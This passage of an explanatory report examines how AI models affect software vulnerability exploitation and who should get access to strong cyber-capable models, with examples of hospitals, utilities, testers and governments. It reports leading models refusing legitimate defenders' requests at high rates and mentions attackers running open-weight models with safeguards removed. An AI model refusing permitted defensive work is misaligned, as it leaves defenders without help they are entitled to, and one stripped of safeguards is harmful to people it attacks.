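The percentage of flaws exploited can also stay low while the problem grows. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers had exploited 18 flaws in each of those months, the share exploited would have dropped from 0.36% to 0.17% without any reduction in attacks.

The low exploitation rate may mean that defenders are ahead. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company fixed in a Chrome update in July. Chrome normally updates itself, so attackers had little time to exploit the flaws. Garrity thinks the evidence so far suggests that the leading models help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws before its makers do.

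But attackers may not have caught up yet. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects a "critical window of risk" before AI makes code safer, much as Carlini and colleagues do. He is an executive at Google Cloud, which sells security services, but the dates are compatible with his view. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in late August, so Google's data end almost exactly when attackers could first download a model that rivaled Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Many of the flaws Anthropic has found are also still secret, so attackers can't use them unless they find them independently.

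Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two possible explanations for why zero-day attacks have risen only slightly. AI models may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or attackers may be finding them and using them quietly. He considers the second less likely because so many security researchers are searching with AI that they should have noticed.

Better data could help show whether defenders are ahead or attackers have only been delayed. Researchers could take all the serious flaws disclosed in one month, such as June 2026, and count how many of them had been exploited after three, six and twelve months. If defenders are ahead, few new cases should appear once most owners have installed the fixes, but if attackers were only delayed, the count should keep rising as they get stronger models. Researchers would also have to track how many machines still lacked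 each fix, since attacks on a flaw can stop simply because no vulnerable machines remain.

When attackers exploit a zero-day, Anthropic could also check whether the flaw's digital fingerprint was already in its public ledger and publish any match. A growing number of matches would mean that attackers were finding more of the flaws defenders had already discovered, before maintainers could repair them. If matches stayed rare while zero-day attacks increased, attackers would be finding flaws that Anthropic had missed.

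Researchers could also set up decoy computers that lack particular patches and record how long each one goes before it is attacked. This method wouldn't rely on victims to notice and report intrusions. It would also measure how often attackers use a flaw, whereas existing counts mainly record whether they have ever used it.

### Organizations that patch late

Another reason attackers have left most flaws alone, according to Murphy and Stone, is that vulnerable targets outnumbered the people skilled enough to attack them. This shortage protected what they call *trailing-edge organizations*, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They contrast these with leading-edge companies such as Google, which can quickly turn new research into better defenses.

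A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The survey covers businesses in general, not hospitals or towns, and a business with a two-week policy may not follow it.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect has been fairly rational. In a simple economic model, criminals attack only when the expected return exceeds the cost. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time and has a 5% chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $2,500, so the criminal doesn't attack. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $2,000, even though the firm's security is no worse.

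In this example, the firm used to be an unprofitable target as long as an attack had less than a 10% chance of success. Now it has to keep that chance below 1%. Better security tools may help, but the firm has to buy them, set them up and keep using them.

Many firms wait until after an attack to spend more on security. They also don't bear all the harm from a break-in. If criminals steal a clinic's records, patients suffer much of the harm, so the clinic may spend less on security than would be best for everyone. Arguments that AI will eventually favor defenders usually assume that defenders respond to a growing threat. If they don't, cheaper attacks lead to more attacks.

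The risk of arrest has also held criminals back. Murphy and Stone say that investigators have often identified attackers from their habits, such as preferring a certain style of exploit or reusing old code. An AI model that writes new code for every attack could remove some of these clues, but it won't remove all of them. The operator of exploit_agent, for example, left comments in Russian in a settings file.

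The argument fits some organizations better than others. Criminals were extorting money from hospitals long before they had language models, so obscurity was not protecting hospitals, and the main risk AI poses to them is more attacks. Criminals still have to negotiate a ransom and move the money without getting caught, and AI may not make those steps much cheaper. If the technical work was only a small part of the total cost of an attack, the number of attacks will rise less than the example suggests.

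Small organizations also get some protection from large suppliers. Apple secures the phones that a town's employees use, and Google secures the computers that host many firms' data. Murphy and Stone accept this but point out that customers often run enough of their own software to need their own defenses.

AI-run attacks are noisy, so defenders can detect them if they monitor their networks. Many trailing-edge organizations lack even standard software for detecting intruders. OKDiario cites research by the security company Kaspersky on attackers who used an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI against schools in Africa and Latin America. The attackers established themselves within two minutes but took three or four days to gain control of the network. A school with good monitoring could remove them during that time.

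### The same flaw at a cloud provider and a small hospital

Suppose a company discloses a serious flaw in its file-sharing program and releases a patch, and attackers begin exploiting the flaw on a large scale four days later, as they did with PaperCut. The rest of the example is invented.

A cloud provider automatically lists every machine that runs the program. Its engineers use an AI model to study and test the patch, install it on 1% of the machines first, and finish installing it everywhere by day 2. Meanwhile, they watch for suspicious connections. When the attacks begin, the provider has no vulnerable machines left.

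The hospital has two computer technicians, who hear about the flaw on day 3. The program came with an X-ray storage system, and that system's supplier has to approve any change. The hospital can restart the system only during monthly maintenance, so it installs the patch on day 30. The table shows the hospital's chance of a break-in before then, depending on when the attacks begin and how likely attackers are to get in each day.

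| When attacks begin | 1% chance per day | 5% chance per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 10% | 40% |
| Day 4 | 23% | 74% |

If AI makes attackers both faster and more numerous, the hospital's risk rises from 10% (top left of the table) to 74% (bottom right). The cloud provider's risk from this flaw stays at zero in all four cases because it always finishes patching before the attacks begin. If attackers had used the flaw before a patch existed, the cloud provider would have been exposed too, but would have had a much better chance than the hospital of noticing them.

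The hospital can be worse off even if AI greatly improves the software it buys. Suppose it used to face four such flaws a year, each with a 10% chance of leading to a break-in, for a yearly risk of about one-third. If better testing by software makers cuts the number to one a year, but attackers now have a 74% chance of using that flaw to break in, the hospital's yearly risk more than doubles.

A patch was available from the start, so a model that writes better patches would not help the hospital. If the supplier approved the patch quickly and the hospital installed it on day 7, the risk at the higher attack rate would fall from 74% to 14%. The technicians could also block outside access to the program on day 3, before the attacks begin. Doctors would then not be able to view X-rays from home for almost four weeks, and the hospital would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

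## Who should get the strongest security models

*Differential access* means giving a capability to defenders earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than to everyone else. Defenders get nothing from a model that its developer keeps secret, and if the developer publishes the weights, attackers get the model at the same time as defenders.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a differential access program. Glasswing mainly gave its partners a head start, which ends when anyone else can use an equally good model. OpenAI's verified users mainly get fewer refusals, which can remain an advantage after the public gets the same model, as long as the public version's safeguards work. A developer can also run the model itself and give defenders only the results, as Anthropic does with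 its free scans of open-source projects.

### The case for narrow, verified and open access

The best argument for limiting access to a few organizations is that some repairs protect far more people than others. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, the update goes out to millions of customers who never applied for access to the model. A short list also gives attackers fewer accounts to steal.

OpenAI argues for giving access to strong models to any defender who passes its checks. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), opposes both unrestricted release and limiting strong models to a small number of organizations. The company says criminals can already do harm with weaker models, so defenders need access now. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios'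 *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

In practice, OpenAI also chooses who gets access first. Its plan prioritizes companies that can protect thousands or millions of other people, starting with the finance industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Anthropic the first AI company to limit a new model to a handpicked group, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* had already made access to its more permissive models invite-only in February. The two companies disagree more about how long everyone else should wait than about who should get access first.

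Supporters of open weights would prefer that nobody control access to the strongest models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint statement that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and others published in July. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Open weights also let a bank search its own code without sending it to an AI company, and nobody can take the model away later. Some signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models. Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation were also launch partners in Glasswing, so they already had early access, which most defenders lacked.

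The choice between narrow and verified access depends on how much a new user would gain and how much an extra account would help attackers. Suppose giving a small software company access would prevent $20,000 of harm on average, but there is a 0.1% chance that attackers would take over its account and do an extra $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, so the company should wait. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, a stolen account might add only $5 million of damage. The expected damage is then $5,000, so the company should get access.

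These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real programs. Narrow access makes most sense when a model is far ahead of anything attackers have, and it gets harder to justify as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI could share goals but disagree about access because they make different guesses about how far behind attackers are.

### A volunteer maintainer

A volunteer may maintain a library that thousands of products depend on, yet the people choosing partners may not know who that volunteer is. Anthropic gave money to open-source organizations and included the Linux Foundation in Glasswing. But IAPS notes that Anthropic had not named all the participants, so it was hard to tell how much help reached maintainers directly. IAPS also calculates that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. Independent researchers are unlikely to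 spend thousands of dollars looking for vulnerabilities in projects that pay little or nothing for reports.

Both companies' verified programs accept maintainers, but using an account adds to a busy volunteer's work. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and Trail of Bits do more of the work themselves. OpenAI reports that the effort has covered 65 open-source projects, identifying 1,885 issues and producing 661 tested patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458.

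Maintainers have accepted 69% of the patches, and some of the others may still be waiting for review. The accepted patches equal about 24% of the issues, roughly twice the share of Anthropic's reports that had led to a released fix by November. The comparison is loose, because an accepted patch may not have been released yet and OpenAI's team worked with far fewer projects. Still, it suggests that a carefully checked patch may help a volunteer more than access to the model would.

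Open weights would let the maintainer use the model without applying for access, but they would also let anyone else scan the library and send in unchecked reports. That could make things worse for a project like curl, which already receives more reports than it can handle.

### A penetration tester

Penetration testers ask models for the same things criminals do. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asked for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and reads login data stored by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of the general model refused. The request is legitimate only if the Mac's owner has agreed to the test, and the request doesn't show whether they have.

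An OpenAI help page says customers must own or operate the systems they test, or have explicit permission. OpenAI can check a tester's identity once, but the permission changes with every client. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company now monitors whether the model's behavior matches the user's authorization. By default, customers' software can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. This makes a stolen account less useful but may be awkward for a tester who works at a different client's office every week.

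Many testers have found the restrictions frustrating. Axios reported in August that the leading models, not only OpenAI's, were refusing defenders' requests at high rates. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's less permissive tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, a news site.

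In OpenAI's own test, Blue users got help with only 2% of advanced requests, hardly more than the public got, which supports part of the complaint. But those requests were for work such as building exploits, and Blue does remove OpenAI's outer filters for finding flaws, studying malicious software and checking patches. Defenders can also download the same open-weight models as attackers, unless their employer forbids it or they lack the computers to run them. Blue's limits therefore don't have to leave defenders with worse tools than attackers, but defenders do lose a chance to have better ones.

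That loss can be large for a specialist. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps says that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. His company had early access, and OpenAI chose the quotation. OpenAI responds to the complaint by saying that researchers who need this kind of help can apply for the more permissive Red tier, where OpenAI can use stronger checks to justify the extra risk.

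Those checks continue after a tester gets access, and they may conflict with a client's wish for secrecy. A tester's conversations with a model can contain details of flaws that the client has not fixed yet. A customer who wants OpenAI to keep no records may get less access, particularly through another company's platform. In November, OpenAI told customers that they could continue to opt out of having their use of Daybreak train its models, according to The Vanguard USA. Opting out keeps the conversations out of training, but OpenAI could still store them to look for misuse.

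OpenAI's action plan also allows the company to lower a user's tier or remove access when it detects abuse. An honest tester can easily look like an abuser, and a sudden loss of access could leave a client's security test half finished. A quick appeal to a person who can read the tester's contract would reduce the harm from such mistakes.

### A rural water utility

Water utilities depend on *operational technology*, the computers that control pumps, valves and other physical equipment. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organizations patched such systems at least monthly. Nearly half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and about as many feared having to stop the equipment.

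A utility can gain from narrow access without joining the program, as long as the manufacturer of its control equipment does. But Glasswing's first round appeared to leave out the big manufacturers, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. IAPS proposed a separate Glasswing for operational technology, possibly led by US national laboratories. Anthropic invited power and water suppliers in June, which partly answers the criticism. Some utilities also run old equipment that the manufacturer no longer fixes, so even finding every flaw in it would not lead to a patch.

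Under verified access, the utility could easily prove its identity but might have nobody to use the model. OpenAI acknowledges this in its action plan and intends to reach small utilities, hospitals and school districts through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says approved partners can build the models into security services they manage for customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a pilot project in which OpenAI is training state and local defenders through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. IAPS had urged Congress to restore that center's funding.

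An intermediary can serve hundreds of utilities with a few trained people. It also becomes a more attractive target, because an attacker who gets into its systems may reach all those customers. Developers should therefore probably check intermediaries more strictly than individual utilities.

Open weights alone would do little for a utility. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized processors. The utility could rent access from a hosting company, but it would still need someone who knew what to ask the model and how to act on the answers.

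OpenAI's $1 billion offer is supposed to help organizations like this one. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the offer begins in the United States and gives priority to water systems, among other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the offer consists of credits, access and training, not cash, and that OpenAI announced it on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applicants may not qualify for either funding or a model.

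If 10,000 organizations shared the $1 billion equally, each would get $100,000 worth of help. A utility could not use the credits to hire a technician, although the training and technical support might partly make up for that. The time limit may be a bigger problem. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within six months, but IAPS reports that organizations in most sectors patch operational technology quarterly or less often, so a typical utility would install patches at most about twice before the subsidy ended.

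### An allied government

All of the roughly 50 organizations in Glasswing's first round were based in the United States, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*, an Australian news article. Australians and New Zealanders still benefited when Microsoft or Apple fixed its products. But the arrangement did nothing for software that only an Australian agency uses, and Australian security companies had to wait while American competitors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks worked with the model.

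IDM thought OpenAI's program offered Australians a more realistic route, because they could apply. Anthropic also invited organizations from more than 15 countries in June. American agencies still get some help that allies do not. In September, OpenAI promised to approve every verified US government body, including state, local and tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue at half the usual price.

Even a government that gets access can lose it. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, examine the US order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Lawyers described it as the first use of export controls on access to a running AI model, rather than on chips or weights. The US government published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Businesses that used the models through large cloud companies also lost access, because the order applied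 to Anthropic. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They think most countries can't do the same with AI, because the cost of training the best models keeps growing and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend that countries use at least two suppliers, store an open-weight model domestically, and regularly practice switching to it. The computers to run such a model would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want allies to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions.

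An open-weight model is a less reliable fallback than it seems. The United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. A copy a government has already stored would keep working but fall further behind as new models came out. The Little Tech Association, which represents startups, argued in a letter to US officials that running published Chinese weights on American computers should not count as dependence on China unless a foreign company keeps some control or can see the data.

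Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the June order is a single case and that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. They would pay to fix those failings before training a national model. The public lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, which would be a short delay for an agency searching old code for flaws. Losing access during an attack could be very serious, so a fallback matters most to the teams that respond to intrusions.

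### A rival AI developer

Google and Microsoft sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, yet both were launch partners in Glasswing. Anthropic had a good reason to include them, since billions of people use Chrome and Windows. A rival would also pass most identity checks, because it is a real company with a security team and valuable systems to protect.

A rival with access to a model could copy some of its abilities through distillation, which OpenAI lists among the risks it wants to prevent. The developer could avoid this risk by doing the search of the rival's software itself and handing over only the flaws and patches, but the rival would have to share any private code. If the developer releases the model's weights openly, everyone gets the whole model, including the rival.

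A developer might also deny a competitor access for commercial reasons and claim the reason is security. Outsiders could ask whether it would give access to a software company of the same size that didn't build AI models. If it would, the developer should have to explain what additional risk the competitor poses.

### Who decides

When Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos Preview, it also decided which companies would be better protected than their competitors. JPMorganChase, for example, could search its systems for vulnerabilities with the model before most other banks. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose partners to help them win customers. But a developer earns money from large clients and bears little of the harm if a software library maintained by a volunteer stays vulnerable. If developers alone decide who gets access, they may favor paying customers too heavily over people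 who can't pay.

Published criteria would let rejected applicants see which condition they failed to meet. OpenAI promises objective criteria, but it writes them itself. Requirements such as having an employer or formal authorization also favor established companies over independent researchers.

The US government now also helps decide who gets access. It helps Anthropic review applicants for its most permissive tier, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. In June, an executive order set up a process for reviewing models before release. Officials may know that an apparently ordinary company works for a foreign intelligence service, a connection that an identity check would probably miss.

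But governments have interests besides preventing misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a government could make access depend on whether a country limits its technology cooperation with China, as the United Arab Emirates did in a broader AI deal with the United States. A foreign hospital might then have to wait for access for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments encourage developers to keep access open for allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams, even when most other users lose it.

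### Does competition widen access or loosen vetting?

Competition gave some defenders another chance to get a strong security model. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, so an electricity company that was not in Glasswing could apply to OpenAI instead. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a person familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who considered it roughly equal to Mythos Preview.

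A criminal rejected by one developer can also apply to others. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of wrongly admitting a particular fraudulent applicant, applying to four developers gives that applicant an almost 8% chance of getting a model. More competitors can therefore weaken vetting overall even if none lowers its standards. Developers could share the names of rejected applicants, but then one company's mistake might shut an honest researcher out of every program.

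There is little sign so far that competition has led OpenAI to weaken its checks for its most permissive models. It added security keys in September, then stricter identity and account requirements and more monitoring with GPT-6 Cyber. It approves every verified US government body for Blue, with less scrutiny of each applicant's needs, but Blue gives users far less help with attacks. The number of approved users doesn't show whether checks have weakened, because it rises both when more honest defenders apply and when a developer approves more dishonest applicants.

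Independent auditors could test whether competition loosens developers' vetting by sending each developer, with its consent, the same mix of genuine and fake applications every few months. If competition only widens access, the acceptance rate should rise for genuine applications but not for fake ones. If fake applications start succeeding more often soon after a rival opens its program, competition has probably loosened the vetting. Developers could also publish how many accounts per thousand they close for misuse, but that figure is less reliable because it also falls when a developer stops looking for misuse.
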